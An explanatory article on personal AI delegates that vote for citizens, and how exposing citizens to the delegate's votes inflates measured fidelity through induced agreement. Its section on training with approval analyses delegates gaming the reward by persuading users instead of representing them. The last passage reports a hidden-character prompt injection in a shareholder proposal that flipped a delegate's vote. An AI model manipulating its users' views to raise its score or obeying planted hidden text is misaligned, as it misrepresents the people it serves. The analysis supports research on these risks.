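# How personal AI delegates change the views of the people they represent

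## What is a personal AI delegate, and how is its faithfulness checked?

A personal AI delegate is a software agent that states opinions or casts votes on behalf of one person. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work out its positions from a stored record of that person's views, called its memory. The person it represents is called the citizen, whether the vote concerns a law, a company's policy or the rules that AI systems must follow.

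Delegates are meant to give people a say in more decisions than they have time for. Most designs also show citizens what their delegate said, so that they can object. But some citizens may adopt a position because they saw their delegate take it. If later asked whether the delegate represented their views accurately, they will truthfully say yes, and their answer will look like evidence of faithful representation even though the delegate caused them to agree.

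### Where the idea comes from

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces proposals for software that stands in for voters back to at least 2005. Most later work builds on augmented democracy, an idea that César Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, dates to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. Each user would have a "digital twin" that predicts how they would vote on a bill before parliament, and the user would correct it when it guessed wrong. Hidalgo argues that people have too little attention to vote on many proposals themselves. When Madrid let its millions of residents help decide how to spend 30 million euros, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes, and he expected participation to fall further if there were more to vote on. He wanted the first systems to be unofficial and non-binding, and he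 thought the software of the time was too weak to produce a competent twin.

Language models have removed much of that technical obstacle. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose an AI political proxy for every voter in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. The proxy would ask the voter first only if the voter's record did not make their position clear.

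*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) argues that company votes might be an easier place to begin. Fund managers vote on behalf of small investors but know little about what those investors want, and few investors tell them. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, 2% of those eligible signed up. An AI representative would predict each investor's vote. In time, it might predict how the investor would vote with more knowledge and time, which raises the old dispute over whether a representative should follow people's opinions or use its own judgment.

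### Maria's vote

The case of Maria, an invented citizen, shows how these parts work together. It follows the steps of Habermolt, a public website where delegates deliberate for their users (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). Habermolt's delegates write opinions and rank draft statements, but Maria's votes yes or no to make the example easier to follow.

Maria keeps the books for a chain of bakeries. When she signs up, the delegate interviews her about her work and her politics. She mentions that her father lost his savings to a builder who billed him for work he never did. She also complains about a former employer who read the staff's emails. Even at this stage, the choice of questions can affect her answers. Low and Duys illustrate this in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* with a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban after answering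 a question about children's mental health, but against it after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

After the interview, the delegate writes down what seems worth keeping. Its memory of Maria is a short text that contains nothing about AI. Two of its lines are relevant later: she thinks people who commit fraud get away with it too often, and she objects to employers reading private messages.

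Some weeks later, a vote opens on whether an AI assistant must report a user it suspects of fraud. Maria has never considered this question. Her delegate checks its memory of her, judges it sufficient, and votes yes because of the line about fraud, though the line about private messages would have supported a no equally well. When the memory leaves a question this open, the language model's general leaning may decide the vote. On Habermolt, opinions that delegates wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues read this as a hint, but not proof, that the model's own tendencies influence the opinions when it doesn't know enough about the user.

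At the end of the week, Maria receives an email reporting that her delegate voted yes because she believes fraud too often goes unpunished. This is an example of exposure, in which the citizen sees or hears the delegate's position, with or without an explanation, before anyone has asked for her own. Maria could change or withdraw the vote, but she finds the message sensible and leaves the vote as it is.

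A month later, the platform asks Maria for her own view on the question and whether her delegate represented her well. She answers that assistants should report fraud and that the delegate did represent her well. The platform records one match on this question, but it would record the same match in two different cases. Maria might have said yes if the platform had asked her on the morning of the vote. This would be independent agreement, which would exist even if she had never seen the delegate's position. Or she might have said no or had no opinion that morning, and hold her present view only because of the email. This would be induced agreement. The word "induced" describes the cause and doesn't imply fault, since the email may have given a good reason.

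### What a faithful delegate would be

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful definition. A digital representative should lead to the same collective outcome as if the person had taken part. The paper also considers requiring the delegate to be a clone that says exactly what the person would say, but finds this standard both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because much of what people say has no effect on the decision. If Maria would have written three angry sentences and her delegate writes one polite one, the result of the vote may be the same. It is too weak because a decision can take several rounds, and small errors in one round can grow in the next.

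Their measure therefore looks at where the whole process ends up. Let π\* stand for the way the participants themselves behave, π̃ for the behaviour once delegates replace some or all of them, and τ for the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome ω. Let Q be a way of valuing outcomes for each participant. The measure is then

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ ),

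where E is the expected value and L is the size of the gap. In words: take the procedure and the valuation for which replacing the people makes the greatest difference, and see how large that difference is. A perfect representative scores zero. Every clone meets this standard, but a delegate can meet it without being a clone.

A standard based on group outcomes can miss errors about one person, though not necessarily in a small group. Jarrett and colleagues applied such a standard to groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom, who had commented on a draft consensus statement before a language model revised it. The researchers replaced human comments with comments from language models, some trained for the task and some not, and estimated how much the people replaced would agree with the final statement. Untrained substitutes lowered that estimate markedly, even when they replaced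 only one person, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all. When another language model compared the final statements with the originals, a single poor substitute did less harm than a whole group, probably because the revising model tended to disregard outliers. One person's influence shrinks further as the group grows. In a ballot of ten thousand, Maria's delegate could vote against her wishes every time and hardly ever change a result, so checking whether it represents her requires comparing its positions with hers.

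Under the definition, the answer that counts is the one Maria would have given without reading the email about a delegate's vote, because she would not have received that email if she had taken part herself. Nobody can observe that answer once she has read the email. Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the strongest basis for any claim of fidelity, and they intend their representatives to simulate decisions, not to replace the people they represent.

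### Four kinds of fidelity check

A fidelity check is any comparison of a delegate's position with what the citizen says. Four kinds are in use or under discussion.

Researchers can check a delegate against answers the person gave before it existed. They hide some of those answers, build the delegate from the rest and see whether it predicts the hidden ones. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) did this with volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted the hidden choices better than a rule that everyone always prefers their own political camp's proposals. However, this check covers only questions the person has already been asked, and Maria's was new.

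A platform can instead ask citizens for their own answers after the delegate has voted. This works for new questions and gives a match rate, the share of questions on which delegate and citizen give the same answer.

Designers tend to check a delegate's faithfulness by having users approve or correct what it does. Fulay and colleagues propose notifying shareholders of each decision and the reasoning behind it, and letting them correct misreadings. Habermolt uses another language model to identify the action most likely to misrepresent the user, and lists it first in the weekly email. Users' responses are hard to interpret. Only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt delegate had submitted an opinion ever revised one, but those who stay silent may either agree or not have opened the email. When a user does make a correction, the platform cannot distinguish an error by the delegate from a later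 change in the user's views.

The easiest check is to ask people to rate their delegate. After the delegates had spoken, Anthis and colleagues asked participants, "Did your AI agent represent your opinions accurately?" Such a rating records an impression, which can be more favorable than the delegate's match rate. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people build agents that spoke for them on household energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but when people and agents separately answered a new set of questions, the matches were mixed. With only 12 people, the study is just an illustration. Fell also warns against treating the separate answers as the truth, because people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift with the context in which they are asked.

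### Why no match rate should reach 100%

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Retest consistency measures how often they do when they are shown nothing in between. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, and repeated them about two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Simulations of the same people, based on a two-hour interview and their other survey answers, matched 72.8% of their original answers. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3%. The simulations thus closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, a better result than their 27% error rate suggests.

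Suppose Maria would say yes to the fraud question on nine days out of ten, depending on her mood and the morning's news. Even a delegate that knows her settled views perfectly can do no better than always vote yes, which matches her answer 90% of the time. If the platform asks Maria on two separate days, her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A delegate that always picks her more likely answer can therefore match her somewhat more often than she matches herself, so retest consistency is a yardstick but not a strict ceiling. For yes-or-no questions with independent answers on each occasion, a retest consistency of 79.5% would put the best possible match rate between 79.5% and about 88%. A score of 97% on such questions would need an explanation other than skill at prediction.

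The survey's questions are about familiar topics such as religion, family and trust in institutions. Maria would probably answer less consistently on a question as new to her as the one about AI assistants and fraud, so the highest score her delegate could honestly get would also be lower.

### Which checks come after exposure

Comparison with earlier answers is free of exposure, because the citizen gave those answers before the delegate existed. Approval, correction and ratings come after exposure, since Maria cannot judge a vote she has not seen. Later answers are free of exposure only if the citizen gives them before seeing what the delegate said or did. Fell's participants answered the final questions without seeing their agents' answers, whereas Maria's platform sent the email first and asked for her view a month later.

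## How can a delegate improve its score by changing its user's mind?

Suppose Maria's delegate guessed when it voted yes on the fraud question, and she now agrees only because of the email. The platform records a match, and her answer goes into the memory as a new line, "Maria thinks AI assistants should report suspected fraud."

That line in the delegate's memory affects later votes. Say the next ballot asks whether a bank's AI system should report customers who seem to be hiding income. The delegate no longer has to weigh her anger about fraud against her dislike of employers reading private messages, because it now has something close to an answer in her own words. If it votes yes and she agrees again, the memory gains another line and the platform records another match, all of which started with one guess.

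Even a careful platform could miss this. It might ask Maria about the bank before showing her the new vote, so that the vote can't affect her answer, but the earlier email has already influenced both her answer and her delegate's memory. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related gap in a film-rating system, which logs when a user enters a rating but not when the user watched the film. This limits the system's ability to detect the effects of its own recommendations. A delegate's memory has the same defect if it stores Maria's answer but not the email that came before it.

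### How far the score can rise

Let M be the match rate if no citizen had seen the delegate's position. Let a be the adoption rate: among the citizens who would otherwise disagree, the share who agree after exposure. Everyone who would have agreed anyway still counts as a match, and a share a of the others joins them. The match rate after exposure is therefore

M′ = M + a(1 − M).

If delegates would match 60 of 100 citizens without exposure, and 30% of the 40 dissenters then adopt their delegate's position, 12 people change their minds and the score rises to 72%. If the same question returns, the delegates vote as before, and 30% of the remaining dissenters adopt the position each time, the score rises to 80.4% and then 86.3%. After k exposures, the score is 1 − (1 − M)(1 − a)^k, where M is the match rate without exposure and a is the adoption rate. The score approaches 100% for any adoption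 rate above zero, but the delegates' votes still match only 60% of the citizens' original views.

A score of 86.3% would not necessarily look suspicious, because an excellent delegate could score that high on yes-or-no questions if people's retest consistency were 79.5%, as in the survey by Park and colleagues.

The gain, a(1 − M), is largest for the worst delegates. At an adoption rate of 30%, a delegate that would otherwise match 40% of answers gains 18 points, while one that would match 90% gains 3, so exposure narrows the gap between their scores. Nobody can work out M from the score alone, because a delegate could score 72% with M = 72% and no adoption, with M = 60% and an adoption rate of 30%, or with M = 44% and an adoption rate of 50%. Someone who knew the adoption rate, a, could calculate M as (M′ − a)/(1 − a), but measuring that rate requires an experiment.

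### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that nobody moves away from the delegate's view. Some people might, for instance because they resent a machine speaking for them. If a share b of those who would have agreed now disagree, the match rate after exposure is M(1 − b) + a(1 − M). With M = 60% and a = 30%, exposure raises the score only if b is below 20%.

It also assumes that a is constant, although some dissenters will change their minds more easily than others. Those dissenters change their minds early, so the ones who remain are more stubborn. The table shows how each change affects the example.

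| What happens at each exposure | No exposure | After one | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of dissenters adopt the position | 60% | 72% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 100% |
| 30% of dissenters adopt it, and 10% of those who agree move away | 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
| Half of the original dissenters adopt it at a rate of 60%, the other half never do | 60% | 72% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 80% |

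When people move in both directions at steady rates, the score settles at a/(a + b), here 75%, whatever M was. A delegate that began at 90% would fall to 75%. In the long run, the score would depend on how people react to their delegates, not on how well the delegates predicted them.

An unchanged score doesn't show that exposure had no effect, either. If b were exactly 20%, 12 citizens would switch to agreeing, 12 would switch to disagreeing, and the platform would still report 60%, although nearly a quarter of the citizens had changed their answer. Individual opinions can shift while the overall distribution stays the same, according to a summary of research on recommender systems published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

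The adoption rate probably also varies by question. People may adopt a position most readily when they have none of their own, and on those questions the delegate has the least information about their views. If half the questions are familiar, with M = 80% and a = 10%, and half are new, with M = 40% and a = 50%, the averages are still 60% and 30%. But the score after one exposure is 76%, not the 72% that the averages give, so working with averages would understate the effect.

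Finally, the repeated rounds assume that delegates do not learn from people who disagree with them, but a better delegate would. Suppose that after the first exposure all 100 citizens state their view and every delegate stores the answer. The delegates of the 28 remaining dissenters now vote as those citizens want, and the delegates of the 12 who adopted the position record it as their citizens' own view. Every delegate then matches its citizen's present view, and 88% match the view the citizen started with, up from 60%. The remaining 12 errors become permanent, because those citizens now agree with their delegates and will never report a mistake.

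### Other ways to reach 72%

A platform could get the same score without anyone changing their mind. Twelve of the 40 dissenters might say yes out of politeness, or to be done with the question, while still holding the opposite view. This problem needs a different remedy from a real change of mind. If Maria has really come to favour reporting fraud, she should also say so when someone asks her without mentioning the delegate, or when she has to cast the vote herself. If she was only being polite, she would tend not to say yes in those situations.

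Dissenters might also stop answering. If 17 of the 40 ignore the platform's questions, 60 of the 83 answers it receives match, which is again 72%. Recommender systems have a similar problem. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) explains that people choose films they expect to like and then rate the ones they watched, so the missing ratings are not a random sample. Citizens whose delegates annoy them may likewise leave first. The bias could also run the other way, if contented citizens never open the email and only irritated ones reply. A platform can at least check for this by counting the citizens who have stopped answering and contacting some of them.

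Induced agreement differs from nonresponse and insincere answers because the citizen answers and means it. Asking citizens whether they are sincere will not reveal it, and neither will getting every citizen to respond.

### Film ratings, television and jokes

Recommender systems have had the same problem for more than twenty years. The system predicts how much a user will like a film, shows the user the prediction, and then collects the user's rating. Its developers judge its accuracy by how close the two numbers are.

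In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) studied how displaying a predicted rating affects the rating a user gives. They used MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota created for research. In one experiment, users re-rated films. With no prediction on the screen, their ratings were highly consistent with their old ones. When the screen showed a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, they tended to move towards it. Some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. In another experiment, users rating films for the first time leaned towards the prediction whether it was accurate or the researchers had skewed it.

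These users said they were dissatisfied with systems that gave inaccurate predictions, so they were not simply fooled. Users might therefore approve less of a delegate overall even while its individual mistakes move their answers towards what it predicted. That would give some protection against a delegate that is always wrong, but probably less against one that is occasionally wrong.

People who rate a film from memory may have forgotten how much they liked it and may take a recommender's predicted rating as a reminder. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for ratings straight after they had watched something. They first reported three such experiments in a short 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

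In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Some saw an invented rating of 4.5 or 1.5, presented as the system's prediction of their own rating. When the prediction came before the episode, people who saw the high one gave 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw the low one gave 2.78. A group that saw no prediction averaged 3.22. The gap between high and low is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. It was about as large when the prediction came after the episode, so the prediction seems to influence how people form their answer rather than how they experience the show. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star and was no longer statistically significant.

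That last result suggests that the adoption rate depends on how reliable the delegate seems. A platform that advertises a high match rate could increase its citizens' trust, which could raise the adoption rate and then the next match rate.

The second experiment used a working recommender system. Each of the 197 participants watched a show they had not seen before, and the researchers gave them the system's real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, participants who saw the raised prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the real prediction, and those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. The difference between these two groups was 0.53 standard deviations.

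In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers altered the displayed predictions by various amounts. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star the prediction was altered. The correlation between alteration and movement within each person averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person rated so few jokes, but assuming a single adoption rate for everybody looks unrealistic.

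Adomavicius and colleagues warn that this pull can artificially improve a system's measured accuracy. Their own figures support the warning less firmly than one might expect. In the second experiment, the gap between rating and prediction had a standard deviation of 0.96 stars among people who saw the real prediction and 0.94 among people who saw none. If seeing the prediction had pulled ratings towards it, the first figure should have been clearly smaller. For the jokes it was smaller, 0.97 against 1.07, but a pull of a third of the way towards the prediction should have reduced it by about a third. This comparison is rough, because the jokes without predictions came last. The experiments leave little doubt that deliberately distorted predictions change people's ratings, but it remains uncertain how much showing an honest prediction improves its score.

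They also cannot give a value for *a*. A shift of half a star would turn a no into a yes only for people who were already near the middle, and liking a comedy differs from taking a side on a law. The flaw in the measurement does apply to delegates, since the predictor influences the answers that people then use to grade it. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) looked for rating displays that weaken the effect.

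### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this kind of influence long before recommender systems existed. In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and can make it false by doing so. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can fail because drivers who hear of a predicted jam may take another road. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can still match the outcome it brings about.

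Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such a prediction becomes either inaccurate or self-fulfilling. A delegate's prediction becomes inaccurate for citizens who move away from the predicted position and self-fulfilling for those who adopt it.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) presents a causal model that helps explain why ordinary data cannot separate the two influences on Maria's answer. Her background affects her answer directly, and it also affects her delegate's vote, which then affects her answer. Comparing citizens whose delegates voted yes with those whose delegates voted no doesn't isolate the effect of the vote, because the two groups had different backgrounds.

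The usual way of testing a predictor assumes that the right answers are the same whichever predictor one tests. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, works with a framework that drops this assumption. Let f be the predictor, x what it knows about a person, and y what that person ends up doing. The pairs (x, y) follow a distribution D(f), which depends on f because people react to its predictions. The fair measure of f is its performative risk,

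E[(y − f(x))²], with (x, y) drawn from D(f),

which is the average squared error on the outcomes that f itself gives rise to. To compare f with a rival h, one would have to measure h's error on D(h), the outcomes that would follow if people saw h's predictions instead.

Developers who compare delegates on stored answers test the rival on D(f), which favours the delegate already in use. In the example of the 100 citizens, a rival delegate might match 70 of their original views, against 60 for the current one. After exposure to the current delegate, 12 of its 40 dissenters have switched to its side. If the two delegates make their errors independently, the rival matched 8.4 of those 12 on average before they switched, and now matches only the other 3.6. Its score drops to 65.2%, while the current delegate scores 72%, so the developers keep the current delegate even though it matched fewer of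 the citizens' original views.

Perdomo calls a predictor performatively stable when none of the predictors it is compared with does better on the outcomes it induced. Stability is a weak reason to prefer a predictor. Perdomo proves that one can always efficiently find a predictor whose forecasts agree with the outcomes they help to cause, but that it may explain none of the variation between people. Suppose undecided citizens each learn that their delegate puts the chance of their voting yes at 50%. If half of them then vote yes, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match the observed frequencies, yet they gave no clue as to who would vote which way. An observer with only the forecasts and the votes could not tell that the forecasts had influenced anyone.

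If the developers then retrain the model on the new answers, its predictions will have altered the data used to train its successor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle. With delegates, it can happen both in each citizen's memory and in the language model that all the delegates share.

### Why training on approval rewards persuasion

A delegate with a fixed language model has no particular tendency to look for positions that people will adopt, but training can create one. Suppose its developers reward it whenever a citizen agrees with its vote after reading the explanation. Maria had a 55% chance of saying no to the fraud question and a 45% chance of saying yes, so a faithful delegate votes no. If she had been inclined to say no, the case for yes, with its reminder of her father's savings, would win her over 40% of the time. If she had been inclined to say yes, the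 case for no would win her over only 10% of the time. Voting yes then earns her agreement with probability 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 67%, and voting no with probability 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 59.5%, so the reward favours voting yes even though she was more likely to say no.

The same holds for wording. With M at 60%, an explanation that raises the adoption rate from 10% to 30% lifts the score from 64% to 72%. The delegate would have to raise M to almost 69% to gain those eight points through better prediction alone. Developers who try several versions and keep the one with the highest approval are also selecting for persuasiveness, even if they believe they are selecting only for accuracy.

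*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in general terms. Standard methods treat what a person wants as a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores each of the system's actions. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. This raises the question of which state of mind's rule should be used to score those actions.

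In one of their examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, even though he originally wanted never to see such material. A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive in this example, but not in every case. If only Bob's final judgment counts, the system has an incentive to convert him even in a single step.

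Citizens usually approve a delegate's vote after reading the email, so their approval reflects their final views. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training works the same way, since people compare answers after reading them, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

An obvious remedy is to reward the delegate only for matching the views Maria held before it said anything. It would then gain nothing by changing her mind on the question at hand. Over a longer period, however, this remedy creates a problem the paper calls lock-in. A system rewarded according to a person's initial preferences will keep serving them after the person has had good reason to change, and may even steer the person back to them. Periodic retraining does not necessarily help, because someone the system has already influenced may restate the influenced preference.

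The paper's baseline for influence is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. This is close to independent agreement and just as hard to observe. The examples are small constructed cases that prove such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whether to count the earlier self's judgment, the later self's or some combination. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that, in many of the examples, the system's best option is to do nothing.

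## What have trials of AI delegates shown about their users' views?

The film and television experiments show that seeing a prediction can change a person's rating, but none of the participants had a delegate. Only a few trials, all recent, have let people see what their own delegate says. These trials found some signs that people's views change and recorded a few cases of someone adopting the delegate's answer, but none measured how often people did so.

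### How far people's budgets moved

In 2026, Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published the largest trial. Its 746 American participants each went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, they divided 100 points of funding, both before and after the process, among four priorities: making companies ask permission before using personal data, restricting government surveillance, building AI with as little personal data as possible, and giving people control of their data and payment for its use.

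In one process, a delegate interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other AI agents. In another, the participant joined the discussion in person. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote a budget alone. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a delegate spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. Elsewhere in the paper, the distance between two budgets is half the sum of the differences across the four priorities, so moving ten points from one priority to another counts as a ten-point change. If the same measure applies here, the average participant with a delegate reassigned about a seventh of the money.

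The average distance doesn't show whether participants moved towards the delegate's position or away from it. A 14-point move in either direction adds the same amount to the average, and neither the main text nor the appendices report which direction was more common.

Even a shift in a known direction would be hard to trace to the delegate. Before participants divided the money again, they had answered the delegate's questions, followed the discussion, and seen three versions of a group budget from another AI agent, the Policy Writer. The delegate's messages were mostly five to fifteen words long and rarely contained numbers, but each version of the group budget gave a percentage for every priority. Participants could have used those percentages as a starting point, especially since the final version came just before the second survey. The percentages were also somewhat arbitrary, because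 the Policy Writer had instructions to shift at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions.

The delegates' instructions also let them adjust the position they argued for when another agent produced strong counterevidence, provided they presented the change as what the participant might think. Some participants may therefore have watched their delegate concede a point and then conceded it themselves. That would be induced agreement, but with a position the delegate had adopted from other agents during the discussion.

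### How much of the change is ordinary inconsistency?

People who divide 100 points twice rarely give the same numbers both times, even if nothing happens in between. In the totals of a yes-or-no survey, some of these changes cancel out because some people switch to yes while others switch to no. They don't cancel out in an average of the distances between people's first and second answers, because every change counts as positive.

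Suppose a participant has a settled view about each priority, but the number they write down varies around it with a standard deviation of s points. If this variation follows a bell curve and is independent between the two surveys, the expected distance between the two budgets is about 2.26 × s. If s is six points, the expected distance is 13.6 points, almost the whole reported change, even though the participant's views haven't changed. Six points doesn't seem implausible for a question most people have never considered, especially as many will round to the nearest five or ten. The budget question in the second survey also began with "Now that you have been through the process", which invites a new answer.

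The true figure for inconsistency could be much lower, but the study has no group that simply answered twice. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which examines debates among language models playing citizens, includes this control by having the models answer the same survey again without debating first. Doing the same with people would have shown how much of the 13.9 points comes from asking twice.

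Subtracting that amount would still not isolate the influence, because random variation and real shifts sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel. If people shift in different directions, the square of the total change is roughly the sum of the squares of the two parts. If asking twice had produced a 12-point change by itself, the process with the delegate would account for a shift of about 7 points (the square root of 13.9² − 12²), rather than the 1.9 left by subtraction. The influence could therefore be sizeable even if inconsistent answers explained much of the measured change.

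The difference between 15.4 and 13.9 is more reliable. The order of the processes was random, and inconsistency should affect each of them about equally, so taking part in person probably changes people's budgets more than having a delegate. One purpose of deliberation is to let people reconsider, and Anthis and colleagues list the person's absence from the discussion as a risk. They don't treat the smaller change as an advantage of delegates.

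In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants prepared for a group discussion with an AI system that guided their reflection, while others were in one of two comparison groups. Policy attitudes moved in the same direction in all three groups, and the overall change did not differ between them. Without the comparison groups, readers might have attributed the whole shift to the AI.

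Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned each delegate a cooperativeness score, from stubborn to accommodating, so their data could show whether more forceful delegates change their citizens' views more. The published results cover only satisfaction, and participants with less cooperative delegates were keener on being represented, compared with speaking for themselves.

After finishing all three processes, participants generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. By then they had already divided the money a second time, so some may have judged the delegate against their new view. Comparing each participant's first budget with what their delegate later argued for would have avoided this problem, but the paper reports only the ratings.

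### Answers collected before the delegate existed

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class that compared delegates' votes with answers their users had given earlier. A week before the class, thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. The teachers told them only that they were collecting preferences. In class, each student talked to Anthropic's Claude about how they like to vote, and the system saved their answers in a file that served as their delegate's memory. The delegates then voted on the same ten proposals and, on average, matched 62% of their students' earlier votes.

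The students voted before they had delegates, so none of the agreement in the score comes from students adopting their delegate's position. Keeping the purpose secret also helped, because students who knew about the test might have voted according to simple principles that a delegate could easily learn, or a week later coached their delegate on the ten proposals.

If anything, surveying the students before they talked to Claude makes the delegates look less accurate. A student might vote no on a proposal about emissions, change her mind while talking to Claude, and end up with a delegate that votes yes. The test would count that vote as an error even though she now agrees with it. If the teachers had surveyed her after showing her the delegate's vote, her answer would have matched it. The 38% of answers that did not match therefore include real changes of mind and ordinary inconsistency over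 a week, as well as the delegates' mistakes. Nobody asked the students the ten questions again, so there is no way to tell how much of the 38% each accounts for.

It is also unclear whether 62% is a good score. Hall and colleagues compare it with the 50% that coin flips would give, but they don't report how the class divided. If 65% of the class opposed a proposal, a program that always voted no would match 65% of the students.

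Two delegates matched all ten answers. The article puts the chance of this happening by coin flips at about 1 in 4,600, which is right for 22 delegates. For 30 it would be about 1 in 2,500, so the test may not have covered the whole class. One of the two students had asked Claude for the hardest and most controversial questions it could think of. The other had told it to push back on his answers, which turned the interview into a debate. The debate could easily have changed his views, yet his delegate still voted as he had a week earlier on every proposal. This is mildly reassuring, although the article singles out these two students because their delegates did best.

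### People who preferred the delegate's answer

The test kept any influence Claude had on the class's views from affecting the score, but it did not show whether Claude had influenced them. Hall and colleagues suspect that it sometimes did. They write that the class was unsure what it thought on many issues, and that at times "it felt more like we were letting Claude do the thinking for us." At other times, Claude put into words a principle that felt right once they saw it written down.

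One student, for instance, asked his delegate how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. It replied that he didn't want to restrict companies, only to make them more transparent. He had never said this, but he thought it was exactly right. The delegate may have found a principle behind his earlier answers, or it may have offered an appealing summary that he then adopted. His agreement fits both explanations, and there is no earlier statement of his view on this to compare with the delegate's.

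Fell's study of household energy comes closer to observing a change as it happens, because the 12 participants gave their own answers before seeing their agent's. During an interview, each responded to three scenarios, then read and commented on their agent's responses to the same scenarios. Occasionally, participants preferred an agent's answer that differed from their own, and some changed their view to match it. Four of the 12 described a response from their agent as "better".

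The cases suggest that this can happen in different ways. One man had opposed automated control of household appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realized that he objected to other people's companies controlling them and would be happy to use smart controls himself. The agent seems to have helped him state his own view more precisely. Another participant wanted cheaper energy for poor households to depend on the time of day they used it, partly so that people wouldn't sit watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it would be for these households to change when they used energy. The participant agreed that the condition would make things harder and then praised the agent for capturing "everything that I would want", although it had contradicted what they had just said. Fell suspects that people sometimes approve of the more considerate person the agent makes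 them out to be.

When a serious disagreement remained, Fell's procedure added the participant's comments to the agent's description and ran the test again. Agreement could therefore come from the agent moving towards the person's view, the person moving towards the agent's, or both. Most participants had seen their agent get things right by the end of the interview, which may explain why they rated it so highly.

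Fell deliberately gives no rates. The participants were also talking to the researcher who had built the agents with them, so some of the agreement may have been politeness. But because the participants had given their own answers beforehand, the study does show that people sometimes drop a stated answer in favour of their agent's. Others kept their own view. One participant was evenly split on whether companies should be allowed to limit a household's electricity in return for a discount. Her agent answered yes, with conditions, and she complained that it had missed her reluctance.

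In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes working with Claude to write a statement of his views on company voting, then giving his delegate a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no because, it said, the proposal presented a contested ideological question as one of human rights. "Its reasoning was my reasoning," Hall writes. He may well be right, since he studies such votes professionally. But he doesn't say that he wrote down his own vote first, and Claude had helped write the statement the delegate reasoned from. A less expert user could have felt the same way about an argument they had never heard before.

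Hall then hid a claim in the proposal that the largest fund managers supported the measure, using characters that a model can read but a person cannot see. The delegate switched its vote to yes, although Hall's own position had not changed. He recognized this as a failure because he had planted the message and already knew where he stood. A citizen who saw only the second recommendation, without knowing about the message or having a settled view, might have adopted a position that came from whoever wrote the proposal.

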